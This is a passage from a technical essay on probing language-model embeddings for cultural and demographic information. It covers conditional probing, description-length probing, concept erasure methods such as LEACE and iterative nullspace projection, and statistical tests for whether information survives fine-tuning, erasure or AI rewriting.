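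In the square example, Mexican texts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and Japanese texts are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The mutual information is 1 bit, but the usable information for a linear probe is zero, because its cross-entropy is lowest when all its weights are zero and it gives each country a probability of ½. A straight line can still classify three of the four points correctly, but this raises the loss on the fourth point by more than it lowers the total loss on the other three.

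If the encoder adds a third number, the product of the first two, that number is 1 for both Mexican texts and −1 for both Japanese ones. A linear probe can then separate them perfectly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information more usable. This is also the best reply to the argument that probing is pointless, because a good encoder computes features that a linear classifier can't compute for itself, and a probe can measure the result.

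The definition refers to the best classifier in V, which researchers never have. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear and similar families, the estimation error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of texts, so halving the error takes about four times as many texts. With about 200 texts and embeddings of 2,560 numbers, the estimate can be far too low.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

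Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from a probe's can hide what the embedding contributes. Suppose a dataset has 100 texts, half Finnish and half Japanese. A word classifier recognises 60 of them from a dish or a name and guesses on the other 40. A linear probe also recognises 60 and guesses on the rest, but not the same 60. It misses some dishes and names because averaging dilutes single words, but it recognises other texts by their setting, which the word classifier can't detect. Both score about 80%, so the difference is close to zero.

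| Texts | Number | Word classifier correct | Probe correct | Classifier with both inputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only from the words | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Clear only from the embedding | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Clear from either | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All texts | 100 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Uncertainty left per text | | 0.4 bits | 0.4 bits | 0 bits |

The probe and the word classifier are both 80% accurate, so the margin is zero, yet a linear classifier that receives both inputs gets every text right. If the probe had recognised the same 60 texts as the word classifier, both accuracies would still have been 80%, but combining the inputs wouldn't have helped, so the accuracies alone can't show whether the embedding adds anything.

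Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose training the combined classifier for this reason. One probe receives only the baseline's input B, and another receives B together with the embedding. The difference is the conditional usable information:

I_V(E→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,E)

In the example, conditional probing gives 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 bits, while ordinary subtraction, H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|E), gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Subtraction penalises the embedding for lacking clues that the baseline has, whereas conditional probing supplies those clues to both probes.

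In the mythology study, the probe on Gemma-4-E2B labelled only three more names correctly than the letter classifier did. Of the 107 names the letter classifier got wrong, the probe may have got anywhere from 3 to all 107 right. Training a classifier on letters and hidden states together would show whether the model really adds so little information beyond the spelling.

Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on ELMo, using its input embeddings as the baseline. Hewitt and Liang had left open whether layer 1 really represents parts of speech better than layer 2 or just makes the word easier to identify. With ordinary subtraction, layer 1 scores 0.20 bits and layer 2 scores 0.16. Conditional probing halves the gap, with scores of 0.22 and 0.20. Conditioning made almost no difference for the sentiment of whole sentences, the closest of their five tasks to a cultural attribute. The layer 1 score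 was slightly lower with conditioning, at 0.17 against 0.18. In theory conditioning can't lower the score, because a classifier can always ignore an extra input, so differences of this size may just be rounding or estimation error.

A small culture dataset would make that problem worse. Adding thousands of word counts to 2,560 embedding numbers makes it even easier for a probe to overfit 200 texts. Researchers could reduce the risk by replacing the word counts with the text classifier's predicted probabilities for texts it didn't train on.

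Usable information can also be measured for each text, which helps show where an embedding contributes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this pointwise version, which is negative when a classifier would have done better to ignore the text. Suppose a probe that chooses between Brazil and Japan would give "Brazil" a probability of 50% without the text, but gives it 10% for a story about a sushi restaurant in São Paulo. The score is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.3 bits. Averaging these scores by topic could show whether a country probe works on topics other than food.

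### How much effort the accuracy takes

Two encoders can also tie in accuracy because the probe has enough data to learn from either, even though one makes the task much easier. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the task is by its description length. This is the number of bits Alice would need to send Bob all the labels if both had the embeddings but only Alice had the labels.

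In the version that is easiest to compute, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels, because Bob knows nothing yet. Both then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, at a cost of −log₂ p(correct label) for each text, and they retrain on everything sent so far. Suppose there are 200 texts with two labels, and two encoders whose probes do equally well in the end:

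| Labels sent | Labels already known to Bob | Cost with encoder A | Cost with encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0 | 25 bits | 25 bits |
| 26–50 | 25 | 10 bits | 22 bits |
| 51–100 | 50 | 15 bits | 30 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 | 25 bits | 25 bits |
| Total | | 75 bits | 102 bits |

On the last 100 texts, the probes have the same cross-entropy and could have the same accuracy. Encoder A still has the shorter code because its probe learned the pattern from fewer examples. Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights, so a more complicated probe makes the code longer. The two codes mostly gave similar results.

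Their results on ELMo show that accuracy can miss differences that description length reveals. With one random seed, a neural-network probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it scored 97.38% and 97.48%, which reverses the order. The description lengths were clearly separated for all five seeds, with layer 1 shorter. In a comparison of trained and untrained encoders on part-of-speech tagging, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained encoder and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

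The method also exposes memorisation. On ELMo's input embeddings, the neural network was more accurate on the control task's random tags (96.3%) than on the real tags (93.7%), but encoding the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones.

*SocioProbe* (2022) uses description length alongside ordinary probes to look for sociodemographic information in averaged hidden states, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it for gender. Papers like these can define "compression" differently, so readers should check the formula before comparing results. Voita and Titov divide the number of bits needed to send the labels without any learning by the actual code length, so higher is better. The gender study inverts this ratio. Encoder A's compression would be 2.67 under Voita and Titov's formula and 0.375 under the gender study's.

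Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that description length depends on the size of the dataset. In their example, one representation is a noisy copy of the label, correct perhaps 80% of the time. A probe can use it after very few examples but never exceeds 80% accuracy. Another representation might need many examples and then allow perfect predictions. The noisy copy has higher accuracy and a shorter description length on a small dataset, but the ranking reverses on a large one. The ranking of the Gemma probes in the mythology study could be similarly unstable, because their accuracy was still rising as training names were added.

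Ambiguous labels also keep the total code length growing with the dataset, however good the probe is. If a statement about mate fits Argentina and Uruguay equally well, encoding its label takes at least 1 bit on average. Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing a target loss and counting how many labelled examples a probe needs to reach it. For cultural labels, that target would have to allow for the ambiguity.

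### Encoded information and task-level decodability

Belinkov observes that researchers often describe probe results with words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them. "Encoded" has the same problem. If it only means that the embedding and the attribute have mutual information above zero, it applies to almost any embedding of an informative text. A more useful definition has to separate what the encoder contributes from how easy the dataset is.

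A probe's cross-entropy has three parts, according to a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises:

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(E;Y) + probe error

The probe error is the average gap between the probe's probabilities and the true probabilities of the labels given the embedding. If two encoders each give every distinct text a different embedding, H(Y) and I(E;Y) are the same for both, because they depend only on the texts and labels. Any true difference in cross-entropy therefore comes from the probe error. Saying that one such model "encodes more culture" than another can then only mean that the probe gets closer to the true probabilities with that model's embeddings.

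Task-level decodability is how well ordinary classifiers can predict a dataset's labels, whatever the encoder. If U is a family of ordinary text classifiers, it is the usable information I_U(X→Y). An embedding encodes an attribute beyond a baseline B, for linear probes, if the conditional usable information I_V(E→Y|B) is above zero. The 100 Finnish and Japanese texts give each quantity a value:

| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example | Can a different encoder change it? |
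|---|---|---|---|
| Total information in the text | I(X;Y) | 1 bit | No |
| Task-level decodability by word classifiers | I_U(X→Y) | 0.6 bits | No |
| Usable information in the embedding | I_V(E→Y) | 0.6 bits | Yes |
| Information encoded beyond the words | I_V(E→Y\|B) | 0.4 bits | Yes |

A high probe score shows only that the embedding contains a lot of usable information. If most texts in a dataset mention words like "sushi" or "sauna", every encoder could score near 1 bit while encoding almost no information beyond the words themselves. Conversely, an embedding with a modest score might help with the texts that a word classifier gets wrong.

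What the last quantity measures depends on the baseline B. If B is the word counts, it measures what a linear probe gains from the embedding beyond vocabulary. If B is the embedding from an untrained encoder with the same architecture, it measures what training made usable to the probe. Control-task accuracy is not another baseline of this kind, because it is measured on artificial labels rather than the real ones.

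### What choosing a classifier leaves arbitrary

All of these measures except mutual information depend on V, and the theory gives no rule for choosing it. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the model stores a property, and researchers need to justify that hypothesis on other grounds. The linear representation hypothesis is one reason to choose linear probes, but it doesn't make them the correct family for every attribute.

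Using the most powerful classifiers available wouldn't show what the encoder contributes. If V contains every function and the baseline receives the complete text in lossless form, the baseline reaches H(Y|X) by itself, and the embedding adds nothing because it is computed from the text. The embedding also adds nothing if V contains only classifiers that ignore their input. The encoder's contribution can be positive only between these extremes, and it may rise or fall as V grows, since a stronger family also improves the baseline.

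The combined classifier can also miss information that is present. In the square example, if B is the first coordinate and E is the second, together they determine the country. But the conditional usable information for linear probes is zero, because a weighted sum can't detect whether two numbers have the same sign. A small neural network would recover the full bit.

A researcher who uses a linear probe must still choose whether to penalize large weights. Without a penalty, rotating or stretching the embedding doesn't change the result, because the probe can adjust its weights to compensate. A penalty discourages the large weights needed to use directions in which the embeddings vary little, so rescaling the embedding can change the result. For a linear text classifier, the researcher must also choose whether the inputs are words, word pairs or letter sequences. Measuring description length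 also requires such choices, because the sender and receiver must agree on a type of probe before they start.

Belinkov describes a proposal to report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity for a range of probes instead of choosing one. For cultural attributes, this could mean reporting the cross-entropy in bits for a linear probe and a small neural network, each with and without the text baseline's input, at several training sizes. If the embedding adds information in all of these settings, the conclusion doesn't depend much on the choice of V. If it adds information only for the neural network, the careful claim is that a nonlinear probe can decode the attribute with a stated amount of training data.

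## Testing whether cultural information survives a change

Many claims about culture in language models are about whether cultural information survives a change. A company may want to erase nationality from its embeddings so that a search through job applications ignores it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, may reduce the cultural differences the model had learned. An AI writing assistant may remove the phrases that mark an author's English as Indian or Nigerian. Researchers can test all of these claims by measuring a probe's accuracy on the embeddings or texts before and after the change.

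The texts, labels, folds, layer and pooling rule have to stay the same in both measurements, so that only the change being tested differs. Picking the best layer afresh each time can result in comparing different layers. In one task in *Refit the Probe*, where probes predict how deeply brackets are nested, accuracy was exactly 100% at two to four consecutive layers in every type of model, so the "best" layer depended on the random seed. *Refit the Probe* avoids this by using the earliest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

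### Frozen and retrained probes

After the change, researchers can run the old probe with its weights frozen, and its accuracy shows whether the old direction still separates the labels. They can also train a new probe on the changed embeddings and measure its accuracy to see whether the attribute is still recoverable.

A frozen probe and a newly trained one can give opposite results. In the example worked by hand, the probe predicts Mexico when x − 0.5y is positive, and it classifies all four training texts correctly. Suppose fine-tuning lowers x by 2 for every text. All four scores become negative, so the frozen probe predicts Japan for every text and its accuracy drops to 50%. But the texts keep the same positions relative to one another, so a new probe needs only a different constant to classify all four correctly. If fine-tuning instead reversed the signs of both x and y, the frozen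 probe would get every text wrong, while a new probe would reverse its weights and get every text right.

Fine-tuning can shift or rotate a whole set of embeddings without removing the cultural information in them, so a frozen probe's failure on a fine-tuned model is weak evidence of flattening. Its success is stronger evidence that the information survived, because the old weights are unlikely to fit the new embeddings by accident.

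A frozen probe can also fail when its own direction is deleted from the embeddings, even if the information is still there. *Refit the Probe* gives an example in which a model stores the label y twice, as the embedding (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), so the frozen probe fails, but a retrained probe reads the second number without any loss. The paper reports the same result in small models that track brackets or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. With retraining, accuracy was 100% before and after the deletion in one model, and went from 98.7% to 98.8% in another. In 58 of 60 runs, deleting one direction changed the retrained probe's score by no more than 0.02.

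### Early removals that a new classifier undid

Researchers studying demographic attributes encountered this problem well before anyone probed for culture. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether a tweet mentioned another user. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the tweeter's race, gender or age from the encoding, and also trained the encoder to make those predictions fail. The labels were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%, and the adversary's final accuracy was near that level.

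Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new network of the same design on the finished encodings. It predicted the attributes with 56.0% to 63.1% accuracy, so the encoder had mostly learned to evade the specific adversary it was trained against. For race and sentiment, the adversary scored 49.0% and the new network 56.0% on the same tweets. The new network scored 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

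The training did remove some information. Without an adversary, a network predicted race from the sentiment encoder with 64.5% accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this to 56.0%, removing more than half of the margin over chance. For gender, accuracy only fell from 60.1% to 58.5%. We need these starting accuracies to tell a large reduction from a negligible one.

Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) tested a method that deletes a "gender direction", roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", from the vectors of words that aren't gendered by definition. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender association in the original vectors, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was 98.25% before the deletion and 88.88% after it. Errors rose more than sixfold, but the classifier still predicted gender correctly for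 most of the words.

The classifier recovered the labels from other relationships between words, such as the closeness of "nurse" to "receptionist" and "caregiver", even though Gonen and Goldberg had used the original gender direction to assign them. For another method, which tries to confine gender to a single number during training, accuracy was 96.53%, compared with 98.65% for ordinary vectors. Deleting the direction that runs from "Japan" to "Mexico" would probably have a similar effect on cultural vocabulary, since "sushi" and "kimono" would stay close together.

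### Removing directions one after another

Iterative nullspace projection is a response to this problem. As *Null It Out* (2020) describes it, researchers train a linear probe, delete its direction, train another probe on what remains, and repeat. For two labels and a probe with weights w, each round replaces an embedding x with

x′ = x − [(w·x) / (w·w)] w

The old probe's score is then the same for every text, and the part of each embedding at right angles to w is unchanged. Researchers stop when a newly trained probe no longer beats the majority-class baseline.

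Removing an attribute can take many rounds of deleting a direction and training a new probe. The small models in *Refit the Probe* have hidden states of 128 numbers. On the task with odd and even counts, it took an average of 66 deletions for a new probe's accuracy to fall to about 52% in one type of model. In another type, a probe still scored 86% after 100 deletions. Larger pretrained models have hidden states of 768 numbers, and accuracy fell to chance within 256 deletions in only 4 of 16 runs. Removing so many directions also damages unrelated information, so researchers should compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.

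Choosing a better direction can make most of the rounds unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) deletes the direction between the average embeddings of two groups. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. The reason can be seen in the embedding (y, y), where the difference between the group averages points along both copies of the label. Deleting that direction removes both copies at once, whereas the probe's direction contained only the first.

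### What LEACE guarantees

Least-squares concept erasure uses the same idea. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, gives a formula for the smallest change to the embeddings that removes all covariance between them and the labels. After this change, every label has the same average embedding.

The hand-worked example already meets the conditions for a simple version. The Mexican texts average (1.5, 0.5) and the Japanese texts (−0.5, 1.5), so the difference is (2, −1). Deleting that direction gives the following:

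| Text | Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mexico | (2, 1) | (0.8, 1.6) |
| B | Mexico | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| C | Japan | (−1, 1) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| D | Japan | (0, 2) | (0.8, 1.6) |

Both groups now average (0.5, 1). In this small example, each Mexican text also has the same coordinates as a Japanese one, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could separate them.

LEACE also takes the spread of the embeddings into account:

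x′ = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ describes how the embedding's numbers vary together. Multiplying by Σ^−½ rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part that covaries with the labels, and Σ^½ reverses the rescaling before the subtraction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that with two labels, the subtraction removes at most one direction. With 22 countries, it would remove at most 21 of the thousands of dimensions in a typical hidden state.

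After this change, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average cross-entropy than one that ignores the text and assigns each label a probability equal to its overall frequency. Cross-entropy is convex in the classifier's scores, so replacing the scores of all texts that share a label with their average cannot raise the average loss. All labels have the same average embedding, so a linear classifier's average scores are also the same for every label. A linear classifier therefore cannot do better than one that gives every text the same scores.

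LEACE's guarantee applies to a linear probe's loss, so the probe's accuracy can still exceed the baseline. In the square example, where a text is Mexican if its two coordinates have the same sign, both groups already average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. A straight line could still classify three of the four texts correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, which can remain informative when the group averages are equal.

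*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that linear erasure doesn't protect against nonlinear classifiers, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the wider problem largely open. *Refit the Probe* cites work in which blocking one nonlinear classifier didn't protect against another.

The attribute can also reappear within a topic. Suppose the first number in the square example is 1 for texts about food and −1 for texts about religion. Among the food texts, Mexico is at (1, 1) and Japan is at (1, −1), so a linear probe can separate them using the second number. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each class of a task. A culture study could train a separate probe for each topic to check whether the attribute reappears.

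Finally, the guarantee applies only to the texts used to fit the eraser. With 216 texts and 2,560 numbers per embedding, the group averages are rough estimates, and new Mexican and Japanese texts may still have different averages. Fitting the eraser on all the texts and then cross-validating the probe has the opposite effect, biasing the probe towards wrong answers. In the table above, a probe trained on any three of the erased texts gets the fourth wrong, because the groups' averages are equal over all four texts and leaving one out tilts the other three towards the wrong answer. Researchers should fit the eraser on the training texts only and apply it unchanged to the test texts.

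### Erasing language and source

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and retrained probes for the language of a text. They estimated language directions in four open models from 7,500 competition-level maths problems in English and ten other languages. Then they deleted those directions from the hidden states for a separate set of 250 grade-school problems in the same languages. They took the hidden state from the last token of each prompt and kept all translations of a problem in the same fold. Before the deletion, the probes identified the language with 100% accuracy in every model, compared with about 9% when the labels were shuffled.

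The table shows the frozen probe's accuracy after three ways of deleting ten directions. The last column gives the lowest accuracy of any retrained probe across all the layers, numbers of directions and deletion strengths tested.

| Model | Frozen: language directions | Frozen: directions chosen without labels | Frozen: random directions | Retrained: lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% | 99.93% |
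| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 99.71% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.85% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% | 99.93% |

In three of the models, the retrained probe still identifies language almost perfectly, so the frozen probe's collapse doesn't show that most language information has gone. The collapse isn't specific to language either. Punglia and colleagues lowered the frozen probe's accuracy about as much by deleting the directions in which the hidden states vary most, which they found without using any labels.

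These results are consistent with LEACE's guarantee. The averages for eleven languages differ in at most ten directions, so deleting those directions should make the averages equal on the problems used to compute them. The probes used other problems, with different translations, where small differences between the averages probably remained. Language is so distinctive that these differences may be almost all a retrained probe needs to identify it. An eraser for nationality could fail in the same way on new texts, so researchers should also test it on texts from another source.

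Punglia and colleagues also tried subtracting only part of each language component. A new probe can compensate for this with larger weights, but if a heavy penalty on large weights prevents that, accuracy may fall even though the information is still there.

Erasure can be useful even if the attribute can still be recovered afterwards. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied LEACE to ten dedicated embedding models so that similarity would depend less on a document's source or language. For summaries of Swiss court cases in German and Italian, they measured how often a document's nearest neighbour was its counterpart in the other language. Erasure raised this rate from 17.5% to 82.6% with E5-large, but only from 0.3% to 2.3% with the much weaker MiniLM. Erasers fitted on one collection also did not noticeably harm performance on other retrieval benchmarks.

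Fan and colleagues based their main conclusions on clustering, retrieval and plots in which the German and French documents merged into one cloud. These methods measure something different from a retrained probe. A distance gives every direction the same weight, so a large difference between languages along one direction can dominate it. A probe can ignore that direction and give large weights to small differences elsewhere. The better retrieval shows that language no longer dominates the distances, but a classifier, such as a nonlinear one, could still recover it.

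Erasing information about a country can also remove some related content. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LEACE alters other information related to the erased attribute. If most texts about saunas in a dataset are Finnish, erasing Finland will also weaken the signal for saunas. It is then hard to tell whether a later probe performs worse because information about the country is missing or because information about the topic is.

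### When AI rewrites the text

Rewriting studies change the text before it reaches the encoder. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, studied whether AI rewriting removes traces of an author's native language from academic English. They fine-tuned two language models on 1,600 abstracts to recognise eight groups, including Japanese, French and both American and British English. The labels were estimated from authors' names and affiliations. Other models then rewrote abstracts from a separate collection.

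For abstracts from 2015 or earlier, macro-F1 was 0.726 with one classifier and 0.715 with the other. After the abstracts were rewritten, it fell to between 0.372 and 0.569, depending on the classifier and the rewriting model. Random guessing would give about 0.125, so the classifiers could still detect some of the information, but the drop is large.

Utami and Sasano used a frozen design, training the classifiers only on original abstracts. Their detailed results suggest that part of the loss may come from a shift in style that was absent from the training data. GPT-4o rewrote 400 of the older abstracts, 50 from each group. After the rewriting, the number that one classifier labelled American English rose from 58 to about 114, and the number it labelled Korean rose from 47 to about 86. (These counts follow from the published precision and recall.) The share of British abstracts it labelled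 correctly fell from 56% to 11%.

Half of the predictions therefore went to two of the eight groups. Similarly, the hand-worked probe always predicted "Japan" when every text shifted in the same direction. A classifier trained on rewritten abstracts might adjust to the new style and recover some of the lost accuracy. Until someone tries that, the study supports the claim that existing classifiers fail on rewritten abstracts, but it is unclear how much of the signal rewriting destroys.

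Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, used the same frozen design for personal traits, with classifiers trained on word counts or embeddings. AI rewriting reduced macro-F1 by about six points on average. For age, it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, against a random-guessing baseline of 0.244. For gender, it fell from 0.694 to 0.623, against a baseline of 0.495. The two falls are similar in points, but the age classifiers lost 85% of their margin over the baseline, compared with 36% for gender. The predictions also shifted towards particular groups, such as older authors and Democrats, so retraining might help here too.

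Counting known phrases avoids the choice between frozen and retrained classifiers. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, did this for 108 features of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. When they asked five models to make texts more professional, the models removed 71.5% of politeness markers such as "kindly", compared with 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary. These counts show exactly which markers were lost, but not whether less obvious traces remain. The measured loss also depends on the denominator. Under the same instruction, the models removed 53.1% of all markers, but the average rate per text was only 11.6%, probably because most texts contained none of the listed markers.

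### Why the starting accuracy matters

Suppose a change lowers a probe's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.92 with one encoder and from 0.70 to 0.62 with another. There are two equally common labels, so the majority-class baseline is 0.50. How the losses compare depends on the measure:

| Measure | From 0.94 to 0.92 | From 0.70 to 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 2 points | 8 points |
| Increase in errors | 33% (from 6% to 8% of texts) | 27% (from 30% to 38% of texts) |
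| Fall in log-odds | 0.31 (from 2.75 to 2.44) | 0.36 (from 0.85 to 0.49) |
| Share of the margin over the baseline lost | 5% | 40% |

The log-odds of an accuracy a are ln[a / (1 − a)]. The less accurate encoder loses four times as many percentage points as the other. Its loss is slightly smaller than the other's as a proportion of the earlier error rate, and the two losses are nearly equal in log-odds. The last row, which also gives the relative fall in normalised gain, shows by far the largest difference between the encoders.

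The best measure depends on the purpose. The increase in errors matters most to someone who relies on the classifier's answers. The share of the margin is more relevant to erasure, because it shows how much of the probe's advantage over guessing has been lost. Log-odds make it easier to compare falls from different starting points, but they don't account for the baseline. Readers can calculate all four measures if a study reports both accuracies and the baseline.

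A small drop in accuracy can matter when accuracy starts high. Suppose each label's scores form a bell curve, both curves have the same width, and the probe's boundary lies midway between them. An accuracy of 0.94 then means that the curves' centres are 3.11 standard deviations apart, and 0.92 means 2.81. That loss of 0.30 standard deviations lowers the more accurate encoder's accuracy by only two points, but the same loss would lower an accuracy of 0.70 by 5.4 points. The other encoder's actual drop from 0.70 to 0.62 corresponds to a somewhat larger loss of separation, from 1.05 to 0.61 standard deviations.

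### Whether the same texts changed

If accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.92 on 500 test texts, the probe makes 40 errors instead of 30. Because the probe classifies the same texts both times, a paired test can compare its results text by text. A test that treats the two scores as if they came from different texts ignores this pairing and gives p ≈ 0.22, which is weak evidence of a real loss.

McNemar's test uses only the texts that the probe got right before the change and wrong after it, or the reverse. If the change had no overall effect, these two outcomes should be equally likely. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

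| Old errors that persist | Errors corrected | New errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 25 | 5 | 15 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 0.28 |

If all the old errors persist, ten texts changed, all from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go the same way with probability 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.002. If none of the old errors persist, 70 texts changed, 40 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, a split that chance could easily produce. The two accuracies are the same in every row, so readers can't judge the difference from accuracies alone.

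For the other encoder, errors rise from 150 to 190. Even if none of the old errors persist, p is about 0.03, so the fall in accuracy is significant at the 5% level however many of them persist.

McNemar's test assumes that the test texts are independent. Several texts from one template, or translations of one problem, may all change together, which makes the p-value too small. When Punglia and colleagues compared the models' answers to the maths problems, they repeatedly drew random samples of whole problems, keeping all the language versions of each problem together. A culture study could sample whole templates in the same way. McNemar's test also treats the two trained probes as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary with different training texts.

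A large p-value doesn't show that the attribute survived intact. If 40 texts get worse and 30 get better, the 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about five. To claim that cultural information survived, a researcher should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then check whether the interval rules out a larger one.

### When accuracy is already near 100%

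When accuracy is close to 100%, a change may remove much of the separation between two labels without causing any errors. In the bell-curve model, suppose the separation falls by a quarter, from eight standard deviations to six. Accuracy falls from 99.997% to 99.87%, so on 500 texts the probe should average almost no errors before the change and fewer than one after it. The probe has about an even chance of a perfect score both times.

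Punglia and colleagues' retrained probes are near this ceiling. Their lowest accuracy, 99.71%, corresponds to eight errors in 2,750 predictions. This is strong evidence for the paper's claim that language is still recoverable, but it can't show how much harder language became to recover.

Log loss, or cross-entropy, can reveal such a change because it also depends on the probe's confidence. If the probe's probability for the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.80 for every text, accuracy stays at 100%, but the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.32 bits per text. Researchers need to use validation texts to choose the penalty on the probe's weights, both before and after the change, because a poorly chosen penalty can also make a probe overconfident or underconfident.

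Researchers can also train the probe on less data. A probe might need 50 labelled texts to reach 95% accuracy before a change and 400 afterwards, yet be equally accurate before and after when trained on 2,000. Description length would also reflect that difference. Researchers should train on the same texts before and after the change, and repeat the comparison with several random selections of texts.

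Harder labels can also lower the starting accuracy, which would make a loss of cultural information easier to see. For example, a probe that separates Mexico from Japan perfectly may have more trouble separating Argentina from Uruguay. But the labels shouldn't be so ambiguous that even a perfect classifier would do poorly.

### Which baseline to use after the change

The majority-class baseline is the right one for testing whether an edit removed an attribute. If the attribute is gone, the edited embeddings no longer help predict the label, so a probe retrained on them shouldn't beat that baseline. If the probe's accuracy only falls to the text-only baseline, the embeddings still contain usable information about the attribute.

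These standards can be far apart. In the mythology study, the letter classifier scored 0.596 and guessing 0.10. Suppose someone edited the hidden states to remove cultural information and a retrained probe then scored 0.60. The probe would have lost its lead over the letter classifier, but the removal would have failed because the probe would still identify the culture six times as often as guessing.

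The text-only baseline matters for another claim, that a model contributes something beyond the wording. For that claim, a score of 0.60 after fine-tuning would be poor, because a classifier given only letters does as well. Conditional probing could check whether the embeddings still add anything beyond this baseline.

When the texts change, researchers must rerun the text-only baseline on the new versions. Suppose rewriting lowers a probe's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 and a word classifier's from 0.70 to 0.60. The probe's margin is still ten points, which suggests that most of the loss came from the change in wording. If the word classifier stays at 0.70 instead, the probe has lost its whole margin even though vocabulary is still as predictive as before.

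### Why a failed probe doesn't prove absence

A retrained linear probe's accuracy can fall to the majority-class baseline even when the embedding still contains the attribute, as the square example shows. Too little training data or too strong a regularization penalty can cause smaller drops.

Linear erasure also rarely destroys the information completely. Two texts become indistinguishable only if their embeddings differ solely in the deleted directions, as texts A and D did in the hand-worked example. This is very unlikely when each embedding has 2,560 numbers instead of the example's two. If every text still has a different vector after erasure, no information about its country is lost in the strict sense.

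After a linear probe fails, researchers can vary the classifier, layer, pooling rule and amount of training data. They can also test the same procedure on an attribute that should have survived the change, such as topic. If the probe detects topic but not country, poor training is less likely to explain the failure. A careful report would list the classifiers that failed, the amount of training data and the smallest effect the test could have detected.

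## Whether the model uses what the probe can read

A successful probe shows that a classifier can predict culture from the embeddings. Concluding that the model has knowledge of the culture, or that culture affects its answers, also requires evidence that the model's later layers use the same information and that the output depends on it. The probe can't provide this evidence, because its weights come from training on the researchers' labels, while the later layers have their own weights.

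The hand-worked example shows how a probe can read information that the model does not use. Suppose the rest of the model uses only the sum x + 2y from each embedding. Text A (Mexico) and text D (Japan) both give 4, and texts B (Mexico) and C (Japan) both give 1. The model therefore treats A and D alike, even though the probe separates them.

"Knows" is also ambiguous. Someone may recognise Ukko as a Finnish name but be unable to name the Finnish sky god. A probe that predicts the culture from the name tests something like recognition.

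### Encoders that carried what they didn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can read a property from encoders trained on a task for which it was useless. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large dataset, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help an encoder classify the pairs. They trained the same kinds of encoder on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both versions for tense using past and present sentences.

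The probe, a small neural network, did almost equally well after both kinds of training. For a recurrent network with averaged states, it scored 82.9% after mixed training and 82.8% after past-tense training, where guessing gives 50%. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. Across four encoders and three properties, the two accuracies never differed by more than 2.6 points. Their automatic rule for finding past-tense sentences agreed with existing tense labels only 89% of the time, so the past-tense training data probably included some other sentences, but so few are unlikely to explain such similar scores.

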